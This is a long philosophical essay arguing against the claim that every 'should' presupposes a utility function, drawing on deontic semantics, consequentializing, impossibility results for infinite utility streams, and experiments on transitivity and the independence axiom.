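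*A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (Caso 2026) does put a utility function into the meaning of "should". Caso starts with Kratzer's ranking and, like Cariani and his co-authors, groups worlds by what the agent does. Suppose the standards are that exactly ten miners survive, that exactly nine do, and that none do. If we know where the miners are, each option meets exactly one standard, so the standards alone don't rank any option above another. Caso therefore gives each standard a weight from the agent's utility function. Caso acknowledges that standards such as "at least nine survive" would give the right ranking without utilities, but includes them for generality.

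They also don't make the theory sensitive to the stakes in the way the changed case requires. Caso illustrates the theory with the averages 5, 5 and 9, but the final definition adds up the utilities of the outcomes an option *guarantees*. If blocking neither shaft saves only one miner, it guarantees an outcome worth 1. Blocking A guarantees no particular outcome and scores 0, so the definition still favours blocking neither.

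### Leaving the rule out of the meaning

Another reply to the argument from stakes is that the decision rule may not be part of the meaning of "should" at all. In *What we know and what to do*, Charlow (2011) argued that solving the miners puzzle requires rethinking how information bears on rankings of actions. Cariani's survey classes Charlow, Carr and some of Cariani's own work as *neutralist*, meaning that they keep substantive ethical assumptions out of the theory of meaning as far as possible. Lassiter is more willing to include such assumptions.

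Kratzer also objected to building information about rational decisions into the meanings of these words. Carr agrees, but points out that Kratzer's own theory does this. Defining "should" as "true in the best worlds" implies that people should choose whichever option might turn out best, which is a reckless rule. Cariani, Kaufmann and Kaufmann's theory builds in the cautious rule instead.

On Carr's account, the context supplies information (with probabilities), values, and a rule for combining them. If the rule is to maximize expected value, we compare 9 with 5. If it is the cautious rule or Omar's, we get the answer that rule gives. A speaker can even name the rule, as in "if the cautious rule is right, we should block neither". That sentence would be hard to understand if "should" already contained a different rule.

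Carr represents values by a function from worlds to numbers, but this does not reintroduce premise 4. Carr calls the single function a simplification and says that a full version would need sets of functions to allow for incomparable values. The rule also doesn't have to use the numbers. One of Carr's examples, "don't violate any federal laws", gives the same result whatever values the context supplies.

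Kolodny and MacFarlane are more permissive still. They let context determine which worlds are ideal given each state of information, whether by expected utility or by moral principles. Carr objects that we can work out from this which "should" sentences can be true together, but not which are true. That is a weakness in a theory meant to predict what speakers will say, but it matters less here because premise 4 is about what every use of "should" has in common. Every use seems to involve some way of telling better from worse, or acceptable from unacceptable, given certain information, and a numerical scale is one such way.

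### Whose function?

Even if every "should" comes with a utility function, we still need to know whose it is. Caso uses the agent's own, which suits advice about how to get what one wants. But Mira should keep her promise to her neighbour even if a day at the beach ranks higher in her own utility function.

Some philosophers would say she has a reason to keep it only if doing so serves something she cares about. Bernard Williams argued in 1979 that people have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from their existing motives. In his example, Owen Wingrave's family insists that he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. Williams thought the family's claim was false or confused. Few views in moral philosophy tie "should" more closely to the agent's own ends, yet Williams didn't suppose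 those ends form a utility function. They include loyalties, projects and habits of feeling, and deliberating about them can mean imagining what a choice would be like or finding time for two things one wants to do.

In 1972, Philippa Foot argued that a "should" sentence can apply to people who have no reason to act on it. She compared morality with etiquette. According to etiquette, you should answer a third-person invitation in the third person, even if you think the custom is silly and so may have no reason to follow it. Foot thought that moral "should" sentences were similar in that they apply to everyone but give reasons only to people who care about such things as justice or the good of others. She later changed her mind. On her early view, the "should" of etiquette refers to a set of rules, and it makes sense even when said to someone whose utility function ranks those rules last.

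Immanuel Kant held that moral duties give everyone reasons, whatever they want. He describes a man who needs money and is tempted to borrow it with a promise to repay that he knows he can't keep. Kant's test is whether everyone could act on that policy. They couldn't, because nobody would believe such promises any more, so the man shouldn't make one. The test divides policies into permissible and impermissible, much as standard deontic logic divides worlds. Christine Korsgaard, a later Kantian, defends the authority of morality differently, arguing that anyone who values anything must value their own humanity, and therefore everyone else's. Even if someone could rewrite these theories as instructions to maximize something, people can understand Kant's "should" without doing so.

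The commenter could answer that the utility function may be the speaker's rather than the agent's. But suppose Mira says she should go to the beach, and her neighbour says she should drive him to hospital. If each is talking about their own function, both can be right, and they don't disagree. The forum post *What is/are the definition(s) of “Should”?* objects to definitions like this because they hide a real moral disagreement. Mira could reply "that's interesting, but I don't care", but not "you're wrong". Kolodny and MacFarlane make the same complaint about theories that tie "ought" to each speaker's information. They compare such speakers to someone in Miami who says that it is warm here and someone in Anchorage who replies that it isn't.

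The remaining possibility is a single correct function for everybody, in which case Mira and her neighbour disagree about what it ranks highest. But moral philosophers argue about whether there is one correct scale of value and whether it is numerical. Those who answer no still use "should" when they argue, and they don't seem to be contradicting themselves.

### Translating "should" into talk of utility

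In the LessWrong post *Normativity and Meta-Philosophy*, Wei Dai (2013) looked for something that the many uses of "should" have in common. A reader, cousin_it, suggested that sentences with "should" would probably translate into something like "action A increases the value of utility function U". cousin_it added that people aren't consistent maximizers, and that the word is unclear to the extent that they fall short of consistency.

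Wei Dai replied that there is no agreed way to express "action A increases the value of utility function U" mathematically. Newcomb's problem, which came up in the same discussion, shows why. You can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a clear box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if and only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box average $990,000, and people who take both average $11,000. But the money is already in place, so whatever the closed box contains, you get $1,000 more by taking both. Two people who want only money can agree on all this and still disagree about what you should do, even though their utility functions are the same.

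Decision theorists say things to one another like "we should express 'action A increases the value of utility function U' in this way", followed by a formula. The sentence seems sensible, but Wei Dai couldn't see how to translate its "should" into a statement about utility without obviously changing its meaning.

Another reader, Pentashagon, suggested that because the formula we choose affects how we act, the sentence could mean that choosing this formula leads to actions with more utility. That is a fair account of why the choice matters, but it doesn't tell us which formula is right. If someone offered us a fortune to adopt a formula we knew to be mistaken, adopting it might well lead to more utility, but the formula would still be mistaken. Pentashagon's translation also uses the phrase "more utility" for the result of an action, and the formula was supposed to make that phrase precise.

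If "should" means "maximizes utility", then "One should maximize utility" is a tautology, because it would mean only that maximizing utility maximizes utility. Yet Omar denies that one should maximize expected utility, and Buchak's theory doesn't require people to do so. They may be wrong, but they aren't denying a tautology. A defender could reply that the sentence involves two functions, so that maximizing your own utility scores highest on some wider scale, such as the good of society. That claim isn't a tautology, but decision theorists don't mean that, and we could ask again why one should do what scores highest on the wider scale.

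G. E. Moore used a similar test on definitions of "good" in 1903. The test has a well-known weakness, which is that people can doubt a claim without contradicting themselves even when it is true. People once wondered whether water was H₂O, and it was. Similarly, what one should do might turn out to be whatever maximizes some utility function. But chemists found out what water is by experiment, and nobody could have found it out by reflecting on the word "water". The commenter, however, argued for premise 4 from the meaning of "should", claiming that the word would make no sense without a utility function.

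## Whether every moral theory can be stated as maximizing something

A defender of premise 4 could appeal to moral theories rather than to the meaning of the word "should". If every theory of what people should do were an instruction to maximize something, each moral "should" would involve a function, whether or not the speaker had it in mind.

Philosophers call this kind of restatement *consequentializing*. James Dreier described the method in 1993, and Douglas Portmore has since developed it. Brown (2011) explains in *Consequentialize This* that we take whatever features of an action a theory treats as relevant and build them into the consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, we count a broken promise as a bad consequence. The outcome of an act is then everything that would be true if someone performed it, including the act itself.

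### One killing or two

Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from each killing someone, but only by killing somebody himself. Many people think he shouldn't. If we just count killings as bad, we get the opposite answer, because two killings are worse than one. Consequentializers usually respond by giving each person a separate ranking. Abe's ranking puts outcomes in which Abe kills below outcomes in which other people do, and Bert's ranking does the same for Bert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives Abe's special responsibility for his own actions as the reason for this move.

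Numbers can express even an absolute prohibition on killing, as long as Abe knows what will happen. Suppose each killing by Abe has a badness of 1, and *n* killings by other people have a total badness of *n*/(*n* + 1). Two killings by others have a total badness of 2/3, and a billion have a total slightly less than 1. So Abe shouldn't kill, however many killings by others he would prevent.

These numbers give the wrong result if Abe knows that he will kill two people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Killing one has a value of −1 and killing two has a value of −2, so by these numbers he should kill today. Anyone who thinks the prohibition still applies has to make the ranking relative to the time as well as the agent, so that on each day, avoiding killing that day takes priority. Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, describes the method as letting value vary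 with the agent and the time.

The function is now specific to one person at one moment, and we have built it from the answers we wanted. In the most general version of the method, we rank the outcome of every permissible act above the outcome of every impermissible alternative. The resulting function is close to the trivial one that assigns 1 to whatever an agent does, because we need to know what Abe should do before we can write the function down.

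### Theories that no single ranking fits

Brown worked out which theories a single complete ranking of outcomes can match. They are the ones that meet three conditions:

- What is right doesn't depend on who is choosing, if the possible outcomes are the same.
- At least one option is always right.
- If X is right and Y is wrong when both are available, Y is never right when X is available.

To see why these are enough, count X as at least as good as Y if X is right when they are the only options. At least one option is always right, so this ranking covers every pair. Suppose that X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, but X is not at least as good as Z. Then X is wrong when Z is the only alternative, so by the third condition it is also wrong when all three are available. If Y were right among the three, the third condition would make X wrong against Y alone, but X is right against Y alone.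 So Y is wrong among the three, and given that, the same reasoning shows that Z is wrong too. That leaves no right option, which contradicts the second condition, so the ranking must be transitive.

The prohibition on killing violates the first condition. Brown concludes that nobody can consequentialize it, because there is no single thing that everyone ought to maximize. Premise 4 could still be true, since it requires only that there be *some* function behind each "should".

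Theories that allow moral dilemmas are harder to state as maximizing something. Suppose Mira has promised three neighbours a lift at the same hour but can drive only one of them. If breaking a promise is always wrong, everything she can do is wrong. But a utility function over a finite list of options always puts at least one at the top, and a maximizing theory would permit that option. Martin Peterson has suggested a circular ranking, with the first neighbour above the second, the second above the third and the third above the first, so that each option has a better alternative and is therefore wrong. But no utility function fits a circular ranking, and nothing in the story makes one promise matter more than another. Dreier replies that theories with dilemmas are implausible, and Brown agrees. They may well be right, but it still makes sense to say "whatever Mira does now, she'll do something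 she shouldn't".

Brown's other cases violate the third condition. One is a theory on which an option is right if its total welfare is at least 80% of every alternative's:

| Welfare of the available options | Right options |
|---|---|
| 120, 100 and 80 | 120 and 100 |
| 100, 80 and 60 | 100 and 80 |

The option worth 80 is wrong in the first choice and right in the second, although the option worth 100 is available and right in both. No single ranking of the options fits both answers. The theory still uses a numerical scale, but it only requires people to get near the top, so a "should" can refer to a function without requiring anyone to maximize it.

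### Doing more than one has to

Mira has one aspirin and a severe headache, and a stranger has a mild one. Suppose relief is worth 10 to her and 3 to the stranger. Taking the aspirin herself would produce the best result overall, but surely she may give it away. The philosopher Theodore Sider proposed a theory that allows this by using two rankings, one of how good outcomes are overall and one of how good they are for everyone except the agent. An act is wrong only if some alternative ranks higher on both. Taking the aspirin is better overall, by 10 to 3, and giving it away is better for others, by 3 to 0, so Mira may do either.

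This theory lets her sacrifice her own interests but not favour them. Suppose she needs two tablets to stop her pain, while two strangers in equal pain need one each. Giving the tablets away is better overall and better for others, so she would have to do it. A variant that Portmore discusses replaces the overall total with one in which the agent's own welfare counts ten times. If each person's relief is worth 1, keeping the tablets scores 10 on that ranking and giving them away scores 2, so she may keep them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that the number ten looks arbitrary.

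If Mira had to maximize a single function, she would be free to choose only when the function assigned both acts the same number. Any small improvement to one act, like the $10 raise in the career example, would then take that freedom away. Giving the tablets away also couldn't be morally better than keeping them, although people usually think an act is morally better when they call it generous.

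### Prohibitions and small risks

The numbers for Abe's prohibition worked because he knew whether his act would kill someone. Suppose instead that he can stop Bert and Carl by an act that has a 50% chance of killing an innocent person. The expected disutility of the act is 0.5, and the disutility of doing nothing is 2/3, so he should take the risk. By the same numbers, he should accept a 99% chance of killing someone to prevent a billion killings. Huemer's (2010) *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* objects that, on views of this kind, the prohibition would almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain.

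We could give killings by Abe infinite weight, or rank outcomes first by how many people Abe kills and use everything else only to break ties. Then the slightest chance of killing someone outweighs any benefit, so Abe can't drive a neighbour to hospital, because he might kill someone on the way. Huemer points out that an absolute duty to keep promises would rule out practically every act, since there is always some chance that the agent once promised not to do it and forgot.

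The remaining option is a threshold. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong knowingly to punish an innocent person. Suppose a court applies her rule by convicting only when the chance of innocence is below 5%, and two unconnected defendants each have a 4% chance of being innocent. The court may convict either one on its own. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, so it seems the court may not convict both. With 100 such defendants, the chance is about 98%. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson 2006) raised the problem of uncertainty for absolutist theories.

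In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply that prohibitions like this one protect individuals. Each defendant can demand that the court be sure enough of their guilt, and no single person faces the combined risk. This is a good account of what a court owes each defendant, but it fits Anscombe's rule less well, because a judge who convicts all 100 can be nearly certain of punishing somebody innocent.

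Even if the reply succeeds, no expected utility function produces a threshold. A large enough benefit outweighs a 6% risk of wrongful punishment if the disutility of that punishment is finite, and no finite benefit outweighs even a 4% risk if it is infinite. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that theories with absolute priorities can still give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. One could, for example, score options on several scales in a fixed order and ignore risks below some minimum, but that rule would differ from maximizing the expected value of one function.

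### Infinitely many generations

Suppose there will always be another generation. A possible future is then an endless list of welfare levels, which economists call a *stream*. Two principles for ranking streams seem hard to deny. The first, *Strong Pareto*, is that one stream is better than another if at least one generation is better off in it and none is worse off. The second, *Impartiality*, is that swapping the welfare levels of two generations makes a stream neither better nor worse.

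A function can satisfy either principle alone. We could add up welfare with weights of ½ for the first generation, ¼ for the second, ⅛ for the third and so on, which satisfies strong Pareto but favours earlier generations. Or we could score a stream by its lowest welfare level, which is impartial, but the score stays the same when only better-off generations gain. Economists already knew that no *continuous* function satisfies both principles. Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, proved that no function from streams to real numbers does, whether or not it is continuous.

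To prove this, we only need to consider streams in which each generation fares either well or badly. There are as many generations as there are fractions between 0 and 1, so we can pair them one to one. For any real number *x* between 0 and 1, let stream *x* be the one in which only the generations paired with fractions below *x* fare well. Let stream *x*⁺ be the same, except that one more generation fares well. By strong Pareto, *x*⁺ is better than *x*, so a function that respects both principles must give *x*⁺ a higher number, which leaves an interval between the two numbers.

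For any larger number *y*, everyone who fares well in stream *x* also fares well in stream *y*, and so do infinitely many others, whose fractions lie between *x* and *y*. If the extra generation in *x*⁺ is among them, *y* is better than *x*⁺ by strong Pareto. If it isn't, we can swap its welfare in *x*⁺ with that of a generation that is. By impartiality the swap makes no difference, and strong Pareto gives the same result. So the whole interval for *y* lies above the whole interval for *x*, and no two intervals overlap. As in the proof about sleep and coffee, there are too many of these intervals to fit on the number line.

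Yet the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson had shown in 1980 that complete and transitive rankings of streams can respect both principles. So someone could hold that we should always bring about the better of two futures, and could rank every pair of futures, even though no utility function matches that ranking.

The two principles on their own give an incomplete ranking that people can use. If two policies differ only in that the 500th generation is better off under one, we should choose that one. The proof uses only the two principles, so it rules out a function for this incomplete ranking too, even one that, like Aumann's, only has to give better options higher numbers. This answers a defender who objects that Svensson only proved that complete rankings exist, and didn't provide one that anybody could use.

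Another usable rule, the *overtaking criterion*, compares running totals. The stream 3, 1, 1, 1, … is better than 1, 2, 1, 1, … because its running total is always higher. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, proved that no real-valued function preserves this criterion's rankings either. In a later version, Crespo and colleagues (2009) extended Basu and Mitra's result to a Pareto condition that need not rank one stream above another if it is better for only finitely many generations.

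In practice, governments choose among a few policies, and a utility function can always represent a complete and transitive ranking of a finite list. If humanity eventually dies out, adding up everyone's welfare also respects both principles. But the commenter wanted a function over whole possible universes, and some of those may last forever. We can also understand the claim that we should treat generations impartially without knowing how long our universe will last.

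### Reasons in place of numbers

*What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List 2017) represents moral theories by specifying which properties of the options matter in a given situation, and which sets of properties outweigh which others. This representation doesn't require a ranking of outcomes.

They apply it to a story by Bernard Williams. An army captain is about to kill ten innocent people, but offers to spare nine if a passer-by called Jim kills the other one. If a theory only minimizes deaths, the number of deaths is the only relevant property, and Jim should accept. A theory that prohibits killing adds the property "the person choosing does the killing" and ranks any set of properties without it above any set with it, so Jim should refuse. The same theory forbids the captain to kill the ten, because that option has the property when the captain is choosing. The theory that requires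 80% of the best available welfare is also simple to represent, since the only property that matters is whether an option reaches that level.

The method can even explain circular verdicts. Dietrich and List adapt an example in the style of Temkin, in which we can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment or save several billion from a very slight one. They suppose that these options have a total welfare of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000. It seems that we should help the 10,000 rather than the one, and the billions rather than the 10,000. But it also seems that we should help the one rather than the billions, because letting somebody die to spare others a trivial harm would be disrespectful. If disrespect outweighs any amount of welfare, and letting the one person die for the billions is the only disrespectful choice, all three verdicts follow,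 and we should help the 10,000 when all three options are available.

The verdicts form a circle, but the weighing of reasons behind them is transitive, so a defender of premise 4 could assign numbers to the sets of reasons. Helping the billions would then get a high number when the alternative is helping the 10,000, and a low one when the alternative is helping the one. A function over the three options can't do that unless we describe each option as including its alternatives, and if we allow that, we can fit a function to any verdicts. Dietrich and List's own method needs a similar restriction. If properties such as "being this option in this situation" could count as reasons, the method would also fit any verdicts, so they have to decide which properties are serious candidates for reasons.

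### Keeping the verdicts and losing the explanation

Two theories can agree on whether every act is right or wrong but disagree on why. W. D. Ross thought that if breaking promises is bad, it is bad only because it is wrong. In a consequentialized theory, breaking promises is wrong because it is bad. *Consequentializing* also reports an objection by Christopher Howard, who imagines that the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. The natural explanation for why you shouldn't is that the sixth person is not a mere means of saving the others. Howard argues that the consequentialized theory replaces this explanation with a self-indulgent preference for keeping your own hands clean.

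Portmore can answer that the victim's value comes first. You owe this person respect, so you ought to prefer the outcome in which you don't kill them, and killing them is wrong because you ought to have that preference. This brings the victim back into the explanation, but the ranking of outcomes now depends on a duty of respect. Someone who goes straight from respect to "you shouldn't kill" skips a step that Portmore thinks is there. That person may be mistaken about the structure of morality while still understanding what "should" means.

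Dreier, by contrast, thinks that a theory and its consequentialized version are the same theory in different notation, as 100°C and 212°F are the same temperature. If he is right, the translation doesn't support the commenter's claim, because temperatures in Celsius don't presuppose the Fahrenheit scale. If he is wrong, the two versions are different theories, and a person can accept the original without accepting the ranking.

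When a utility function fits a moral theory, its existence is a fact about the pattern of acts the theory permits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes the claim that such a function exists as mathematical, with no further metaphysical commitment. The function can still be useful. For example, the philosopher Seth Lazar restates his own theory of duties as maximizing a utility function so that he can apply decision theory to it when the facts are uncertain, without claiming that the duties come from the function.

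We can also translate in the other direction, restating utilitarianism in Kant's terms by assuming that an act respects humanity if and only if it produces the most happiness. The same acts are right under both versions, but it would be absurd to infer that utilitarians presuppose Kant's principle whenever they say "should".

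## What experiments can show about the assumption

Mr S., Mira and Omar are invented, so the commenter could reply that real people are more orderly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* dates the first doubts that expected utility theory describes actual choices to the mid-twentieth century. Many experiments in psychology and economics have added to those doubts since the mid-1960s.

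An experiment could test whether people's choices fit the axioms, whether people accept the axioms after thinking about them, or whether the axioms are part of what "preference" means. A result about one needn't settle the others. If half of all shoppers made circular choices, they might still wish they didn't, and we would still have to decide whether the attitudes behind those choices count as preferences.

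### Tversky's gambles

The best-known experiment on circular choices is one that Amos Tversky published in 1969. He used five gambles, each with a single prize:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7 in 24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8 in 24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9 in 24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10 in 24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11 in 24 | $4.00 |

The subjects saw the chances as sectors of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected people to ignore these small differences and pick the larger prize, choosing a over b, b over c and so on. But the difference in chances between a and e is easy to see, so he expected them to choose e. Voorhoeve and Binmore think Alice uses the same shortcut with her dial.

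Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to this pattern. Each faced all ten pairs of gambles 20 times, with other choices in between to stop them from remembering their earlier answers. People often change their answer when asked the same question again, so Tversky counted someone as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. On this measure, some of the eight had circular preferences, and hundreds of later papers cited the result.

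Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that Tversky's measure can classify preferences as circular when they are not. Each of Mira's circular preferences had two of three considerations (exercise, reading and speed) in its favour. Suppose she cares about only one of these on any given morning, and about each equally often. Then she chooses the bicycle over the bus on two mornings out of three, the bus over the car on two out of three, and the car over the bicycle on two out of three. The measure classifies her preferences as circular, although her ranking is transitive every morning.

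Changing rankings can't explain every pattern of choices, however. Suppose Mira chooses the bicycle over the bus 90% of the time, and the bus over the car 90% of the time. Each preference is missing on at most 10% of mornings, so she has both on at least 80%. If her rankings are always transitive, she must choose the bicycle over the car at least 80% of the time. If she does so only 70% of the time, no mixture of transitive rankings can produce her choices, even though Tversky's measure shows no violation. In general, if rankings are always transitive, the chance of choosing x over y, plus the chance of choosing y over z, minus the chance of choosing x over z, can't be more than 1.

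When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this condition to Tversky's data, six of his eight subjects fell outside the limits. But some deviation is to be expected by chance with only 20 choices per pair, and just one subject's was too large to explain in this way. They then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened, adding a second set of money gambles and a set with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. This gave them 54 sets of choices. Two broke the limits significantly, both from the same student, and a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time would produce two or three in 54 anyway. The test was not toothless: in a simulation with 1,000 patterns that no mixture of rankings allows, it detected 77% of them. (It also found significant violations in four of the twelve gray jays from an earlier experiment on birds.)

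So Tversky's experiment is much weaker evidence of circular preferences than it is usually taken to be. It doesn't follow that people's preferences are transitive, and Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of circular preferences might also fit their data. Their explanation also raises a problem for the commenter. If Mira's ranking changes from morning to morning, each ranking has its own utility function, and an AI told to find *her* utility function would have to decide which mornings' rankings to use.

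### What a test has to assume

Davidson and colleagues pointed out in 1955 that choices alone can't refute transitivity. Mr S. has to make his three choices at different times. If each choice is identical with his preference at that moment, then each could come from a different transitive ranking, and nobody could establish how he ranks more than two options. They thought it more plausible to treat a preference as a disposition that lasts for some time, with choices as evidence of it. A test of transitivity then also relies on the assumption that the disposition didn't change during the experiment.

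Regenwetter and colleagues drop that assumption and let rankings vary, but they must assume instead that the pair on offer doesn't influence which ranking the subject has at the time. If Mira's ranking could depend on the pair, transitive rankings would fit any choices, even a circle that she repeated every day.

Their subjects, like Tversky's, had to pick one gamble from each pair and couldn't say they had no preference. Such an experiment can't test completeness, because it produces a complete set of choices whatever the subjects think. Subjects can also choose in circles if they pick arbitrarily between gambles they can't compare, as Mira might with her careers.

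Similar problems arise with *preference reversals*, which psychologists discovered around 1970. One bet gives you a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise costs you $1. Another gives you an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise costs you $1.50. Many people choose the safer bet but ask a higher price to sell the long shot. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that careless answers or a lack of real money might explain this. In 1979 they reported experiments designed to rule out such explanations, and the reversals still occurred.

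Suppose someone chooses a safer bet over a long shot, but would sell the safer bet for no less than $3.80 and the long shot for no less than $5. Then she seems to be indifferent between the long shot and $5, to prefer $5 to $3.80, and to be indifferent between $3.80 and the safer bet. By transitivity, she should prefer the long shot to the safer bet, which contradicts her choice.

This reasoning assumes that her price is the amount she finds exactly as good as the bet. To encourage honest prices, Grether and Plott drew an offer at random and bought the bet if the offer was at least as high as her price. But naming a price under these rules amounts to choosing a lottery that gives her either some amount of money or the bet. The economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showed in 1987 that if she violates independence, the best price to name may differ from what the bet is worth to her. Her preferences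 could then still be transitive. Or perhaps a question about prices makes people think more about the size of the prize, so that their preference depends on how they are asked. The reversals are real, but we can't tell from them which axiom or assumption to give up.

One response is to test all the axioms together, as *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) did for each subject separately. For the vast majority of subjects, departures from independence were small compared with departures from completeness and transitivity, or from the rule that better chances of more money are better. A theory that gives up only independence, like Buchak's, would therefore leave most of the misfit unexplained. This counts against the view that Allais found the one weak point in an otherwise accurate expected utility theory. But choices that don't fit a single ranking could come from slips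 or changes of mind, as in Tversky's experiment.

### Savage's second thoughts

A defender of the axioms can accept all this and say that people would follow the axioms if they thought more carefully. Mongin (2019) emphasizes in *The Allais paradox* that Allais offered his two problems as an argument about how a rational person may choose, rather than as a prediction about ordinary people.

In May 1952 Savage presented his axioms at a conference in Paris that Allais also attended. Over lunch Allais asked him to choose between some gambles, and Savage's answers violated one of the axioms. Of the gambles in the earlier table, he preferred A (the certain $1 million) to B, and D to C. Savage later reworked the problem by imagining the draw from 100 numbered tickets.

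Describing the problem in percentages makes it hard to see what the two choices have in common. Using numbered tickets instead, Savage reasoned that he could ignore numbers 12 to 100. If one of the other 11 comes up, both choices are between $1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Savage preferred the certain million, so he kept his preference for A, switched from D to C, and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

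Savage's change of mind is a good example of someone coming to accept an axiom by reflection, though he had more reason than most people to want it to be right. The ticket presentation also isn't neutral, because it puts identical prizes in the same column, which makes it easy to ignore that column. If we had described A as the only option that can't leave you with nothing, Allais's answers would have looked obvious. Savage needed a reason other than the axiom itself to trust the ticket version more than his original impression.

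### Hearing the other side

The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried this kind of reflection on other people in 1974. Their 29 subjects answered a version of Allais's problems, read an argument against their answers, and answered again. Those who had violated independence read Savage's argument, and those who had respected it read Allais's. Allais's pattern was still the most common afterwards. However, the experiment was small and the money was imaginary.

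A later experiment at a German university repeated the test with 147 people and real money:

| First answers | Argument they read | Changed sides |
|---|---|---|
| 60 violated independence | Savage's | 32 |
| 87 respected independence | Allais's | 33 |

The number of people who violated independence hardly changed after they read the arguments, going from 60 to 61. Before reading them, about as many people showed Allais's pattern as showed its reverse (taking the risk in the first problem and playing safe in the second), but afterward 50 showed Allais's pattern and only 11 the reverse.

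Nobody has a good argument for the reverse pattern, and most people who started with it gave it up, which suggests that reflection removed some mistakes. But reflection also led others to start violating independence, so we can't assume that people who think harder will end up agreeing with Savage. The participants had each read only one argument, and we don't know what they would have decided after a longer debate.

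### Asking about the rules themselves

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people about six axioms, including transitivity and independence, before showing them any particular gambles. They explained each axiom as a rule, using coloured circles to represent lotteries. Subjects could accept a rule, letting it determine a later choice, or make that choice themselves. About 85% accepted each rule. Only about 10% accepted "opposite" rules such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, you get C over A", so subjects weren't just accepting every rule.

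The subjects then made 33 choices designed to tempt them into violations. Wanting to follow a rule didn't help them to follow it. Subjects who had accepted a rule violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed each subject every conflict between a rule they had accepted and the choices they had made. Subjects could change their choices, drop the rule or leave things as they were:

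| Rule (number of conflicts) | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules (468) | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity (41) | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence (96) | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance (194) | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All opposite rules (124) | 20% | 35% | 33% |

These are percentages of conflicts, not of people, and some people had many. In the few remaining cases, the subject either changed their choices but still broke the rule, or both changed their choices and dropped the rule. *Dominance* is the rule that you should choose a lottery if it gives you a better chance of reaching each level of winnings.

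Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. For transitivity, the figures support them well. But a person might also change a choice merely because a rule they had agreed to said so, and the opposite rules provide a way to check. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one rule at a time. People corrected their choices significantly more often to fit the real rule than to fit its opposite in only two cases. One was transitivity, and the other was *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which says that if you would choose A from A, B and C, you should also choose A from A and B. (Davidson's tenant, whose choice depends on whether a third house is available, breaks this rule.)

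In an online experiment with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck found no clear difference between the independence axiom and its opposite: subjects changed their choices in 31% of conflicts with each. When their choices conflicted with independence, subjects who did worse on a test of careful thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop independence (36% against 17%). Those who did better were about equally likely to do either (27% against 30%). If everyone accepted independence on reflection, we would expect the more reflective subjects to side with it more often.

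Bayle and colleagues also ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. It confirmed the effect, but on a smaller scale. On average, subjects corrected 21% of their violations of the rule and 7% of their violations of its opposite. Surprisingly, 51% of them had initially accepted the opposite rule. It is unlikely that half of them wanted a rule that would reverse their choices, so some had probably not understood what they were accepting.

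This makes it difficult to interpret the people who keep violating independence. Bayle and colleagues suggest that these people may reject the axiom, but also that rules about mixed lotteries may be too complicated for people to notice when they violate them. Dominance was the most popular of the six rules, with 90% accepting it, and almost nobody would defend choosing worse chances of the same prizes. Yet subjects left about half of their conflicts with it unresolved. So leaving a conflict unresolved is weak evidence that someone rejects the rule.

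*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts the two ways of asking. Nielsen and Rehbeck explained rules in the abstract and asked for agreement before any choices, while other researchers have argued with people about choices they had just made. People may well agree to an abstract rule before they see what they would have to give up to follow it, but they may also cling to a choice they have just made. The commenter needs both transitivity and independence, and the evidence we have favours the defenders of transitivity but is mixed for independence.

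### Evidence about a concept

Even if everyone accepted transitivity on reflection, that would support only the normative claim, as the money pump does. A subject who corrects circular preferences thinks that she had them and that they were mistaken, and Savage described himself as reversing a preference.

We could study the concept more directly by telling people about Mr S. and asking whether he prefers each job to the next. If nearly everyone who understood the story said yes, it would be hard to argue that the ordinary word "preference" excludes such cases. If they said that he must be confused about what he prefers, the constitutive claim would gain some support. Either result would show how people use the word, but the commenter could still recommend using it differently.

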